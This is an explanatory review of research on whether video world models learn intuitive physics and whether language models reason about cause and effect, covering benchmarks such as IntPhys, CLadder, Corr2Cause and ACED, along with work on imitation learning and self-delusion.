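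### Does this knowledge have to be innate?

According to the core knowledge hypothesis, humans have innate or very early systems for reasoning about objects, space and number. Its supporters point to similar abilities in other animals, including chicks. Some AI researchers have programmed knowledge of objects and three-dimensional space into their models. V-JEPA has no such built-in knowledge, and Garrido and colleagues conclude that a system can acquire intuitive physics through a general learning method.

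Their best evidence is that the model needed little video. A version trained on only 128 hours of online tutorials still scored over 70% on every type of event in IntPhys. The exact training task also mattered little. When the researchers hid random pieces of the video instead of large blocks, the IntPhys score fell by only about 5 points.

This is good evidence that a learner can get some of this knowledge without having it built in, but much weaker evidence about infants. The network trained on the equivalent of 30 years of video by going through the same 128 hours about 2,000 times, which no infant does. It also failed to learn solidity, one of the principles that infant researchers have studied.

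In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) used training data closer to an infant's experience. They trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three children between the ages of 6 and 32 months. They then tested it on IntPhys2, a newer benchmark with moving cameras, changing shadows and more natural obstacles.

| Model and training videos | Accuracy on IntPhys2 |
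|---|---|
| V-JEPA, children's head cameras (472 hours) | 50% |
| V-JEPA 2, large video collection (1.73 million hours) | 52% |
| VideoMAE, children's head cameras | 53% |
| V-JEPA, online tutorials (128 hours) | 54% |
| People | 96.44% |

Every model was close to guessing, so the table is little help in judging whether a child's view is better or worse than online video. At ten waking hours a day, 472 hours is also less than seven weeks of a child's life. The table does show that the high scores on IntPhys don't carry over to more complicated scenes, even with thousands of times more video. That weakens the case against innate knowledge, because the model hasn't yet learned most of what it was supposed to learn without help.

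### What the networks represent

Some cognitive scientists think people have something like the physics engine of a video game in their heads. A physics engine stores a few quantities for each object, such as its position, speed and direction, and uses the same quantities to work out every kind of event. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) looked for such quantities in V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAEv2.

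Researchers trained probes on every layer to tell physically possible videos from impossible ones. In V-JEPA 2, probe accuracy was close to chance in the early layers, then jumped to between about 85% and 95% roughly a third of the way through the network. The jump came at the same relative depth in all three sizes of the model. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers and fell towards the output, much as the Othello network's board was harder to read after its last layer.

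A ball's speed was readable from the earliest layers, but its direction became readable only at the point where possible events could also be told apart from impossible ones. The parts of the activity that carried information about direction overlapped with those that carried information about possibility no more than chance would predict, whereas a network that worked like a physics engine would presumably use direction to judge whether an event was possible. Direction was also spread over dozens of dimensions. When the researchers edited the activity along only one of them, the direction their probes read was still more than 80° from the target, but editing along all of them reduced the error to less than half a degree.

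The two abilities do depend on some of the same components. Around this depth, certain parts of the network combine information from neighbouring patches and frames. When Joseph and colleagues suppressed this process, the probes' accuracy on impossible events fell from 78.3% to 61.7%, and the fit for direction (R²) fell from 0.97 to 0.14. Accuracy at classifying still images hardly changed. They conclude that the network builds on shared processing of motion to compute physical information separately for each task.

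The evidence against a physics engine in V-JEPA 2 is good but incomplete. Even a physics engine might keep shape changes separate from direction of motion, because noticing that a cube has turned into a cone doesn't require knowing which way it was moving. The study also showed only that its edits changed a probe's output, and didn't test whether they changed V-JEPA 2's own predictions about the ball.

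### A sphere, a platform and a gap

Even if a network contains physical information, its prediction error may respond to something else. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, tested this by showing V-JEPA 2 the same motion in a setting where it was possible and one where it wasn't. A sphere fell towards either a solid platform or a gap, then either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. It could physically stop only above the platform and keep falling only above the gap. The model saw the first second of each clip, up to just before the sphere reached that height, and predicted the next three seconds.

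Average prediction error was higher when the sphere stopped than when it fell, whether there was a platform or a gap beneath it. A measure of physical surprise would be higher for falling through the platform and for stopping over the gap. The error followed the sphere's motion and depended too little on what was underneath.

Hristov and colleagues also set a threshold, using separate scenes, above which a clip counted as impossible. On 256 new arrangements, it flagged these shares of the clips:

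| | Sphere stops | Sphere keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | 100% (possible) | 54% (impossible) |
| Gap | 99% (impossible) | 38% (possible) |

Over the gap, the threshold correctly classified 99% of the impossible clips and 62% of the possible ones, an average of 80.7%. Over the platform, it misclassified all of the possible clips and correctly classified only 54% of the impossible ones, an average of 27.1%, which is far worse than guessing. The overall average of 53.9% is slightly better than guessing, but it hides the difference between the two settings.

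This is more consistent with the earlier results than it may seem. Garrido and colleagues found high scores for support and no gain for solidity. A model that predicts that objects will keep falling, whatever is beneath them, would correctly assign high surprise to a sphere hanging in the air, but would wrongly do the same for one that lands on a platform. The 98% on IntPhys came from an earlier version of the model and mostly reflects other kinds of violation, such as objects that vanish or change shape.

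Motion and colour also affected the error. In a different set of videos, with a smaller V-JEPA 2, repeating a single frame throughout the clip usually produced more error than the real, moving clip. Tinting a whole clip lowered the error, although the physics was the same. The sphere test covers one kind of computer-generated scene, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes occur in real footage. But researchers already use scores like this to pick out physically plausible videos, and using this one would have meant rejecting every video in which the sphere landed normally.

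### Measuring the physics in generated videos

Video generators produce frames that people can watch, unlike V-JEPA, which predicts representations. Most are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by a written prompt and often by a first frame. Their makers increasingly present them as simulators in which robots could practise or plan, which requires events to unfold correctly as well as look real.

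In *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested eight video generators on 40 simple physics experiments. They gave each generator the first frame and a description of each experiment, generated four videos of it, and used tracking software to check the videos against physical laws. Most checks use ratios, because a video has no known scale. For example, a ball thrown at 45° should travel four times as far as it rises, so if it rises 100 pixels, it should land 400 pixels away.

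The best model, Seedance 2.5, scored 57.76 out of 100. MiniMax H3 scored 54.89, and the weakest, CogVideoX 1.5, scored 18.81. The test didn't include Google's Veo, OpenAI's Sora or Kuaishou's Kling, so other current generators may score higher.

The scores varied widely between experiments. All eight models scored above 93 when water in connected vessels had to settle at the same level. In free fall, where an object should fall four times as far in twice the time, the average was 26.61. Every free-fall video passed a separate check that the objects and events were clear and consistent, so the models produced a convincing fall with the wrong timing. In other experiments, a low score may mean that the required event never properly happened, because a video that failed this check got no credit for its physics.

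When floating ice melts, the water level stays the same, and Seedance scored 95.61 on an experiment showing this. If a stone is frozen inside the ice, the level should fall, because the stone displaces its own weight of water while the ice keeps it afloat but only its own volume after it sinks. All eight models, including Seedance, scored zero for physics on this second experiment. A model that always left the water level unchanged would pass the first experiment and fail the second, so Seedance's success with plain ice is weak evidence that it represents why the level stays the same.

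The measurements seem sound in clear cases, since simple animations that obeyed the laws scored 97.53 on average. For generated videos, the method ranked pairs the same way as a human judge 51.58% of the time (counting ties), while two human judges agreed with each other 56.60% of the time.

### Changing one thing in the scene

The ice experiments differ in one cause, the stone. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) made such comparisons systematically in *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*. They built 50 chain reactions in a simulator, then deleted, moved or resized one object at a time, or changed its mass. These are interventions in the full sense, and the simulator supplies the correct outcome with and without each change.

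If you remove the fourth domino from a row of ten, the first three should still fall and the rest should stay standing. A video generator can fail by letting the later dominoes fall anyway, or by changing what the first three do. Li and colleagues scored nine openly available generators on both kinds of failure, using scales from 0 to 1. The models rarely produced the changes the intervention should have caused. They were also poor at keeping everything else the same, with top scores of only about 0.25 to 0.30. Some pairs of videos were almost identical despite an important change, while others differed in the wrong ways.

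The models often failed before there was a chain of causes to continue. In 84.4% of the 90 videos that the researchers examined closely, the first error was that objects didn't stay consistent or an expected event didn't happen. The scoring was also strict. It compared each video with a single simulated outcome, although a small difference at the start of a chain reaction can lead to a different but equally possible ending.

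In *CRONOS*, Begiristain, Dünkel and Kortylewski (2026) allowed for this by accepting any of several possible outcomes. They used simpler events, in which an object rolls off an edge, hits another object, or passes behind one. They then changed the camera's viewpoint, the surroundings, the object or its colour. A new colour or viewpoint shouldn't affect the physics. Changing the colour usually made the least difference, but changing the viewpoint substantially altered the quality of every model's videos. This suggests that the models' predictions depend on how an event looks from a particular angle.

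The best model in this test, MiniMax H3, succeeded in 36% of videos. A video that obeyed the laws of physics could also fail if the background shifted or an object's appearance changed. Cosmos3-Super, for instance, averaged 0.92 out of 1 for physical plausibility but succeeded in at most 30% of videos. In the one available comparison of model sizes, size alone didn't help. The larger version of Cosmos 2.5 succeeded in 14% of videos and the smaller one in 23% when they could see a short opening clip. Begiristain and colleagues left out Veo, Sora and Kling because outsiders can't reproduce results from closed systems.

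### Do generators encode more than they show?

A generator might contain physical information that it fails to use when it makes a video. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *YoCausal* without generating videos. They added noise to 1,232 real videos, played forwards and backwards, and measured how well 13 generators could remove it. They counted a larger error on the reversed video as surprise. Several models showed this more often than chance would predict, though people were clearly better at telling which way a video was playing.

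A model can notice that a video is reversed without understanding causes. A car driving in reverse looks odd because cars seldom do it, while a broken vase reassembling itself also puts the effect before the cause. Xie and colleagues therefore subtracted each model's score on videos without a clear cause and effect from its score on videos with one. Some models that were good at detecting reversal, such as LTX-Video and HunyuanVideo, did poorly on this measure, while models in the Wan and CogVideo families did best. Even a high score would be indirect evidence of causal understanding, because the causal videos may simply contain more unusual motion when reversed, and the test doesn't involve intervening in the scene.

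In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) used probes instead. They ran three video generators in reverse on videos of possible and impossible events, from the finished video back to noise, and recorded the networks' activity. Probes on one generator, a small version of Wan, distinguished possible from impossible events with an average accuracy of 81.27%, against 71.36% for a version of V-JEPA 2. Probes on the compressed video that the generators take as input reached only 50%, so the networks must compute the information themselves. Probes could also recover a ball's starting position and speed from the activity.

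The comparison somewhat favours the generators because it averages over all the layers, and V-JEPA 2 carries little of this information in its first third. At V-JEPA 2's best layers, probes trained by Joseph and colleagues reached about 85% to 95% on IntPhys. Even with that correction, it is striking that a network trained only to remove noise does about as well.

Esmati and colleagues conclude that video generators can encode physics that their videos violate. Their probes support the claim that generators encode physics, but the evidence of faulty videos comes mainly from other studies. Probing also involves a different task from generation, because the probes read the network's response to a finished video, while a generator has to produce one from noise. Many people can similarly see that a drawing of a horse is wrong without being able to draw a better one. When the researchers disrupted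 individual layers, the ones that mattered most for the plausibility of the generated video weren't the ones where the probes worked best. Esmati and colleagues describe their results as mainly correlational.

### Perception, action or language

These experiments bear on a long-running dispute about where understanding of the physical world has to come from. Yann LeCun, one of the researchers behind V-JEPA, thinks language is the wrong place to start. In a lecture quoted in *Why the AI field's biggest names are betting billions on 'world models'* (Goldman, 2026), LeCun argued that systems that manipulate language fool people into thinking they are smart, but are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". LeCun left Meta and launched AMI Labs to build world models, and Fei-Fei Li founded another world-model company, World Labs. Each company has raised about $1 billion.

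The case for starting with perception is that people rarely write down what everyone can see. Few texts mention that a cup stays where it is when you look away, or describe exactly how a falling towel folds, but video is full of such facts. The poor results of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2-VL on the tests by Garrido and colleagues offer only limited support for this argument. Those models date from 2024 and had to answer a written question about each pair, while V-JEPA was scored directly on its prediction error. Garrido and colleagues say their results don't rule out language models learning intuitive physics.

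The opposite view is that language could supply most of what matters. Lampinen and colleagues pointed out that text contains many reports of interventions. It also contains general laws that a learner might never infer from examples, such as the law of gravity in the orbit experiments. Words can also describe causes that a camera can't record. When Li and colleagues changed an object's mass, the first frame did not change, so a generator could get that information only from the written prompt.

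In their experiments with longer prompts, describing the whole chain of events instead of just the starting scene raised the average score for getting the events right from 0.193 to 0.325. The score for motion in the right place at the right time rose only from 0.043 to 0.067. The fuller description therefore helped the video generators much more with what should happen than with how it should unfold. This limitation may matter less for a language model that only needs to know whether the last domino will fall, since it may not need the exact motion. But the language models in those experiments also showed that knowing a law in words doesn't guarantee using it.

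On present evidence, the strong version of either view looks doubtful. V-JEPA 2 was trained on more than a million hours of video but still scored close to chance on IntPhys2, so watching hasn't been enough for this kind of model. Su and colleagues suspect that the missing ingredient is action, since children see the results of their own movements. Models that take actions as input make some use of them. When Hristov and colleagues gave three such models the wrong action for the same outcome, the prediction error rose in each. But the error also rose when they changed only the colours, so learning from actions didn't by itself make it a reliable measure of physics.

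Su and colleagues point to BabyView, a collection of videos from children's head cameras that also includes data on how the cameras moved. Training the same network on that footage with and without the movement data would test their idea fairly directly.

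## Language models answering questions about cause and effect

A language model may answer a question about causes correctly because the answer was in its training data, or because it can work the answer out from the information in the question. Much of the debate over whether these models understand causes is about how much of their success comes from each.

### Recalling a cause and deriving one

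A typical recall question comes from the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, a collection of 108 pairs of quantities. One pair is altitude and temperature, and the task is to decide which affects the other. The collection includes measurements so that statistical algorithms can look for the answer in the data. A language model usually gets only the two names, but it doesn't need the measurements because many books mention that the air gets colder as you climb.

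Zory, gwet and plim are made-up names for three quantities, so no book can help answer a question about them. Suppose they have no hidden causes in common. Zory and gwet each correlate with plim but are independent of each other. Does it follow that zory causes plim?

1. Zory and gwet are independent, so neither affects the other.
2. If plim caused both of them, or if one affected the other by way of plim, zory and gwet would correlate. They don't.
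3. The only arrangement left is that zory and gwet both cause plim, so the answer is yes.

With one premise changed, the conclusion that zory causes plim no longer follows. All three pairs now correlate, but zory and gwet are independent among cases with the same value of plim. Zory could affect gwet through plim, gwet could affect zory through plim, or plim could cause both. Zory causes plim only in the first of these arrangements. (Both this answer and the previous one assume that no effects cancel out exactly.) The example follows the format of Corr2Cause, a test that Jin, Liu and colleagues introduced in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023) to measure this skill separately from knowledge of the world.

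Recalling known causes is no less valuable a skill than inferring new ones. The doctors who distrusted the asthma rule did so because they already knew that asthma was dangerous, and they could not have learned this from the hospital's records alone. But recall doesn't help with a new drug or with software written last week.

### The causal parrot argument

In April 2023, Zhang, Bauer and colleagues judged in *Understanding Causality with Large Language Models* that language models could answer questions from existing causal knowledge, like several experts combined, but could not yet discover new knowledge satisfactorily. At about the same time, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported high scores on causal benchmarks, including the Tübingen pairs. The GPT models they tested also beat earlier methods on counterfactual questions, according to the survey *Contextual Causality with Large Language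 Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026). The survey adds that CRASS, a widely used test of counterfactual reasoning, is fairly simple, since a typical question is what would have happened without one given event.

In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) offer a less flattering explanation for such scores. The causal hierarchy theorem seems to stop a system from learning the effects of interventions from observation alone, but they point out that the observed data may themselves contain statements about causes.

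One example is the correlation between a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates, which wealth probably explains. You can't tell from the records of chocolate and prizes alone whether eating more chocolate would win a country more prizes, but anyone who has read that wealth explains both can answer without analysing the correlation.

Zečević and colleagues conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only when the causal fact was in its training text and repeating it was the best prediction. They call this reciting. They concede that tracing the facts through the training text would be extremely hard, so they tested only the models' answers.

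Some of their questions used invented words. They told the models how Quab, Blaong and Wahrg affect each other and asked what followed. GPT-3 got none of the six questions right and GPT-4 got all six. No text contains facts about Quab, so GPT-4 must have learned at least a rule for linking causes into chains. The rule is very simple and six questions are very few, but even this is more than the conjecture allows. They suspected that GPT-4 had seen some of their other questions in training, but didn't report the same suspicion about these six.

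Their criticism of the Tübingen pairs is more convincing. One pair consists of the week in which somebody took a measurement and the protein content of a cow's milk. Getting the direction of cause and effect right from those names shows very little, and the makers of the collection don't guarantee that all their answers are correct. A high score is good evidence that a model has learned what people say about subjects such as altitude, but no evidence that it could work out which of two variables causes the other when nobody knows yet.

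### Tests that supply the premises

To build Corr2Cause, Jin and colleagues generated every distinct causal graph with up to six variables and worked out which correlations each would produce. They marked a causal claim as valid only if it was true in every graph that fitted the stated correlations. Most claims are invalid, so a model that always answers "no" is right 85% of the time. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which combines the share of valid claims a model finds with the share of its "valid" answers that are correct.

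GPT-4 found 48% of the valid claims, but only 21% of the claims it called valid were valid. Its F1 score was 29 out of 100, compared with 20 for guessing by coin toss. A much smaller model scored highest of the 17 tested, with 33.

Fine-tuned models scored well on the original questions but much worse when the wording or variable names changed. A version of RoBERTa, another small model, reached 95 after training on the questions, but fell to 55 when Jin and colleagues reworded the causal claims. The largest GPT-3 fell from 86 to 47 when they renamed the variables, so that A, B and C became Z, Y and X. Renaming the variables would not affect a model that went through the steps in the zory example.

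CLadder, another test from 2023, has 10,112 yes-or-no questions spread over Pearl's three levels. Each question states which variables affect which and usually gives some probabilities, and a program calculates the correct answer. *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2025) describes two kinds of question meant to stop models from answering by recall. Some include an irrelevant variable, such as ear shape, which is said to affect tar in the lungs, and others use only nonsense words. GPT-4 scored 70% overall and 62% on counterfactuals, compared with 50% for guessing.

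Some CLadder questions include a misleading correlation. In one, talent and effort both affect admission to elite institutions, and the correlation between talent and hard work among admitted students is −0.66. The question is whether talent affects hard work among these students. The correct answer is no, because selecting on a common effect, here admission, creates a correlation between causes that were unrelated. Suppose half of all applicants are talented, half work hard, the two are unrelated, and a college admits anyone with at least one of these qualities. Half of its talented students will be hard-working, but all of its untalented ones will be, because otherwise they wouldn't have got in.

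### What reasoning at length has changed

We can infer little about today's leading models from these scores. Models have since improved, and much of the improvement came with reasoning models, which developers train to write out their reasoning at length before answering.

*Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) tested OpenAI's o3-mini on Corr2Cause. The model reached an F1 of 66, and 84 when the task was split into four separate prompts. With the split, 91% of the claims it called valid were valid. The prompts named a standard algorithm for finding causes and explained its steps, which are essentially those of the zory example. So the model could carry out a known procedure on unfamiliar variables, but the study didn't test whether it would have thought of the procedure itself. Both scores are also for the original wording of the questions, and the fine-tuned models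 had done badly when the questions were reworded.

Vamosi and Forkert tested two fairly small reasoning models, versions of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, on CLadder. The models scored 78% and 84% on their own, and 87% and 89% when they debated the questions they disagreed on. Larger models do better without a debate. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) used CLadder's program to generate 9,866 new questions. On these, GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored 81% when it answered directly and 95% when it reasoned first. With reasoning, it also scored 94% on the original questions with nonsense words, about the same as on the other original questions. On this test, reasoning has closed most of the gap that used to appear when questions had invented variables.

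Models that answer immediately still rely on familiar words. *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) replaces these words in CLadder questions with placeholders, so that "smoking" becomes X1 and "cancer" becomes X2, and leaves the rest of each question unchanged. On questions about interventions, the accuracy of five small models fell from 62% to 54%. Nine larger models lost 6.7 points on average, and those from 2025 and 2026 did no better than the older ones. The drop almost disappeared on questions that already used nonsense words, and it was largest on subjects such as vaccines, where a model is likely to have a default answer.

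Yu and Zhou found much larger drops, of 30 and 18 points, when they gave the larger models two tests of everyday causes. But they replaced every noun in these tests, and a common-sense question may have no answer when nobody can tell what it's about. The drops are therefore poor evidence of anything except that the models needed the nouns to answer the questions.

### Are the models exploiting the test?

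Clarke and colleagues don't believe a score of 95% shows causal reasoning. They trained a random forest, a simple method that combines many decision trees, on surface features such as a question's length, the first two probabilities in it and phrases like "more likely". It scored 87%. Many questions about a treatment's average effect, for example, can be answered just by comparing two probabilities and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease". CLadder questions have been online since 2023, so language models could have learned such patterns in training.

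Researchers also deleted information that a causal calculation needs. Without the causal graph and the background, five leading models' scores fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Without some or all of the probabilities, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. In one question, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" changed GPT-5.2's answers from reliably right to reliably wrong.

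That last result is hard to excuse, but the deletions are weaker evidence than they look. A person given the numbers without the graph would probably assume that nothing else interferes, and would often be right. A person asked about smoking without the numbers could still make a decent guess. Neither deletion shows what a model does with the graph or the numbers when it has them.

The scores for individual types of question, in percent, also fit the shortcut explanation rather badly:

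| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.5, direct answer | GPT-5.5, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of a treatment | 97 | 96 | 100 |
| Trap with a common effect | 100 | 57 | 95 |
| Counterfactual without chance | 49 | 70 | 94 |
| All types | 87 | 81 | 95 |

The trap questions have the simplest pattern in the test, because the answer to "Does X affect Y?" is always no, whatever the numbers are. The random forest learned this perfectly. A model that had learned CLadder's patterns should have learned this one too, yet GPT-5.6 Sol got only 70% of these questions right with reasoning, and GPT-5.2 only 59%. On counterfactual questions with deterministic rules, the random forest did no better than chance, while GPT-5.5 got 94%. The forest may have missed subtler shortcuts, but it's more likely that reasoning models do work out many of the answers, and that some of them still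 make a mistake that statistics courses warn about.

Clarke and colleagues' other main piece of evidence is CounterBench, a separate test of counterfactuals with abstract variable names. Every GPT model scored between 48% and 53%, with or without reasoning, while the random forest trained on CLadder scored 79%. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the skill doesn't carry over at all, because the prompt asked for a one-word answer and nobody has yet explained why GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did equally badly when they are almost 40 points apart on CLadder.

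### What a reader can learn about causes

People who accept all these scores can still disagree about what they mean. On one view, text offers only second-hand causal knowledge. Zečević and colleagues suggest that learning from physical measurements can count as understanding, whereas reading the encyclopedia article does not. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) make a related case in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* Their example is a person who comes home to a wet lawn and infers that it rained. They argue that a language model can produce the same explanation because those words tend to follow a description of a wet lawn. On their account, the model proposes explanations without checking them against the world, and even its written reasoning imitates how people set out theirs.

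If this view means that models can only repeat causal facts, high scores on questions with nonsense words count against it. Those scores don't refute the claim about imitation, because the training text also contains procedures for causal inference. But students learn those procedures from books too, and a system that follows them reliably on new variables will correctly predict the effects of interventions, whether or not we call that understanding. The point about checking is stronger, because a model that only reads and writes can't find out whether a sprinkler wet the lawn.

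The opposite view is that models can learn cause and effect well from text, because it records so much of what people have tried. Lampinen and colleagues argued this using reports of experiments. Pietsch goes further in *Words as Difference Makers* (2026), arguing that training itself resembles experimenting. To predict the next word, a model has to learn which differences in the preceding words matter. Changing "dry" to "wet" in "she struck the dry match" changes what should follow, while changing "she" to "he" does not. Pietsch argues that a model can infer causal structure this way from enough varied text, and that this structure matches the world if the text is well chosen.

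That condition matters a lot because writers, unlike experimenters, don't vary one thing independently of everything else. In the pneumonia hospital's notes, "asthma" would appear with "recovered" more often than it should, so a model that learned only from such notes would make the same mistake as the risk models. Text avoids this problem when it reports what happened after somebody intervened, or states the cause directly.

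Text is also a skewed sample of causes, because people often write that one event led to another but seldom that two events were unrelated. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is one reason GPT models tended to infer causes where there were none. (Qwen models often made the opposite error and failed to infer a cause that the passage supported.) *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that predicting words in order teaches a model the order of the sentence, which may differ from the order of cause and effect, as in "the road was wet because it had rained". It concludes that models mainly rely on memorised causal knowledge. The results on nonsense words suggest that this is no longer true of reasoning models, at least when a question supplies all the premises.

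Jin and colleagues take a third approach, which is to measure inference on unfamiliar variables, wherever a model's facts came from. This seems the most useful standard for anyone who wants to use a model on a new problem. But the tests built on it leave out the important step of judging whether the evidence supports a causal conclusion at all. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that CLadder states the causal graph and the numbers, so a model never has to make that judgement. The pneumonia records came without a graph, and the right response was that the records couldn't settle the question.

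There is little evidence on more realistic problems, and it is less encouraging. Clarke and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jin Du and others that tested models for pitfalls such as looking only at survivors. It found that the models' conclusions changed with the names of the variables. According to Zhao and colleagues, models that did well on passages of a few sentences did much worse on long ones where an event had several causes of different strengths. Both findings come from models that are now at least a year old, and reasoning may have helped here as it did on CLadder.

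*Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) cites a proposal that language models should never decide whether a causal link exists or which way it runs. That rule is too strict for altitude and temperature, where a model can recall the answer. But these tests give no good reason to relax the rule for a hospital's own records, where the model may have nothing to recall and nobody gives it the causal graph.

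## Learning to experiment: from watching an expert to running trials

When records can't settle a causal question, somebody has to run an experiment. Language models learn mostly from text that other people wrote, so they mostly read about experiments instead of running them. Lampinen and colleagues tested whether agents that never acted during training could learn to experiment just from examples of past experiments.

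### Copying an expert who experiments

The simplest test had five variables, A to E, linked by a causal graph that changed from one episode to the next. The agent first had five turns to experiment. In each turn it could set one variable to 4 or −4 and see what happened to the others. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and had to choose which variable to set.

The agent learned by imitating recordings of a programmed expert that set each variable in turn and then took the best action for the goal. The recordings covered 1,277 different graphs, and D did not affect E in any of them, even indirectly. In the test episodes, D had the strongest influence on E, but the agent still earned close to the best possible reward.

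This works because the recordings contain a procedure that doesn't depend on the graph, which is trying every variable and then using the results. A crude version picks whichever variable moved E most. The agent's choices matched the expert's more closely than they matched the choices of this rule or of one based on correlations.

The agent still needed to experiment in each new episode. When Lampinen and colleagues removed the experiments, or only let the agent watch the variables change naturally, it did much worse. It also needed variety in training, handling new graphs less well when the recordings covered 428 graphs and poorly when they covered 195. In a larger version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered, and the agent learned to experiment only on those, even when the cue marked a combination it had never seen.

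### What explanations add

A harder task used objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. In each episode, the agent earned a reward for picking up an object that was unique in one of these features, which was hidden from it. It could experiment with a "magic wand", for instance by turning one of several squares into a triangle and picking it up. Agents learned the task much better when they also had to predict a written explanation of each result, such as that the hidden feature was shape.

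Explanations helped even when the data didn't identify the cause. In another version, the rewarded object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so agents couldn't tell from the rewards which feature mattered, just as they couldn't tell from the CoinRun levels whether the coin or the end wall mattered. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape later chose by shape, and those that had learned to predict explanations about texture chose by texture.

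Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. They gave it four example episodes in which colour or shape mattered but texture never did. Chinchilla could then handle an episode where texture mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. The expert in these examples always tried colour, then shape, then texture. When the expert instead stopped experimenting as soon as it had the answer, Chinchilla did far worse on episodes where texture mattered.

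These graphs were small and had no feedback loops, and few experiments were possible. In the task with five variables, the expert also discovered the causal structure during the recording, so the recording included the results that justified its final action. Real recordings often lack such results.

### Mistaking one's own action for evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) shows what can go wrong when the expert knows something that the recordings leave out. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box has the prize and opens it, so every recording ends with a prize. The recordings show only which box the expert opened and what was inside, so a network that learns to predict them correctly will predict a prize whichever box the expert opens.

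Now the network has to choose. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. In the recordings, opening box 1 was perfect evidence that the prize was in it. The network therefore predicts a prize with certainty, although the chance is only a half:

P(prize | do(open box 1)) = P(prize is in box 1) = 0.5

The prize's location confounds the choice and the outcome. The network mistakenly treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, which Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion. This mistake differs from the imitating driver's reliance on the brake light because the network predicts the expert perfectly.

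Another of their examples shows how the mistake can stop an agent from learning. There are five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. An imitator starts with a 20% belief in each machine, tries machine 3 and wins nothing. If it counts its own choice as evidence, its belief that machine 3 is the best becomes

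(0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 0.15 / 0.45 ≈ 33%

So the belief goes *up* after a loss. The correction is to treat the choice as an intervention, which removes the 0.6 and the 0.1 and leaves only the evidence from the result:

0.25 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.75) = 0.25 / 3.25 ≈ 8%

Ortega and colleagues ran each version three times for 20 rounds. The uncorrected imitator settled on a wrong machine in two of its runs, while the corrected one came to favour the best machine in all three.

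To train a network to make this correction, Ortega and colleagues let it choose and then ask the expert what to do in the same situation. Training adjusts the network towards the expert's answer, but the episode continues from the network's own choice. This requires an expert who is available during training. They consider the problem open when only recordings are available. A recording can't continue from a choice the expert didn't make, and more recordings don't reveal what the expert knew. The problem is smaller if the network can observe the hidden fact itself, as it could if the boxes had glass lids. In the task with five variables, the agent got the missing information from its own experiments.

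The same mistake can occur in a language model, because each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next. In ordinary text, someone who writes that cheeseburgers are on the menu has probably seen the menu, so a model may treat that sentence as evidence even when the model itself wrote it as a guess. Most current models are also trained on their own outputs. Lampinen and colleagues expect this to give them more robust causal strategies than passive training alone.

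### A greenhouse with about 25 controls

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gives current models a much harder test. A language model has to find out why the output of a simulated production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, has dropped, and recommend a repair. Each system has about 25 controls and 26 measurable signals. A hidden causal model determines the result of any experiment the agent chooses.

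One world is a greenhouse whose yield has fallen. The agent reads a report that lists every signal and control with its usual level and range, and describes when the loss began. The cause is that irrigation runs at about 12.1 pulses a day when the best setting is 25.6. This damages the leaves through two hidden stages. Three treatments relieve the damage without removing its cause, and three other controls reduce the yield above a certain dose. Canopy temperature and soil moisture are correlated with the yield only because all three depend on when the crop was planted, so an agent that relied on the correlations would wrongly blame temperature or moisture.

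The agent can measure 400 units of the system as they are, set any combination of controls on a fresh batch of 400, or write code to analyse its data. It has 15 experiments in total. On each turn it sees only the latest result and its own notes from the turn before, although its code can still use the earlier data.

The grader then runs the recommended repair on the hidden model and calculates

benefit = (result with the repair − result with no repair) / (result with the best repair − result with no repair)

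A repair passes if its benefit is at least 0.9. Setting irrigation to 25.6 raises the yield from about 690 to about 1,040 grams per square metre a week. If that is the best possible repair, the agent has to reach a yield of about 1,005 to pass, so it must set irrigation roughly right.

The agent must also explain the cause. In this world it should name leaf damage as the sign of the hidden problem, identify the two misleading correlates, and say that more frequent irrigation helps. Each part earns up to one point, and the average must be at least 0.8. An agent that misses one correlate scores (1 + 0.5 + 1) / 3 ≈ 0.83 and passes, but one that names the wrong sign scores at most 0.67 and fails.

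### How the models did

Chen and colleagues tested 12 models on 54 worlds and accepted an answer only if both the repair and the explanation passed. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 43% of worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%, each averaged over three runs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 13% and Claude Haiku 5.5 11%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all six open-weight models stayed below 4%. Single runs are unreliable, since GPT-6.1 Sol's three runs on the same worlds scored 43%, 22% and 31%.

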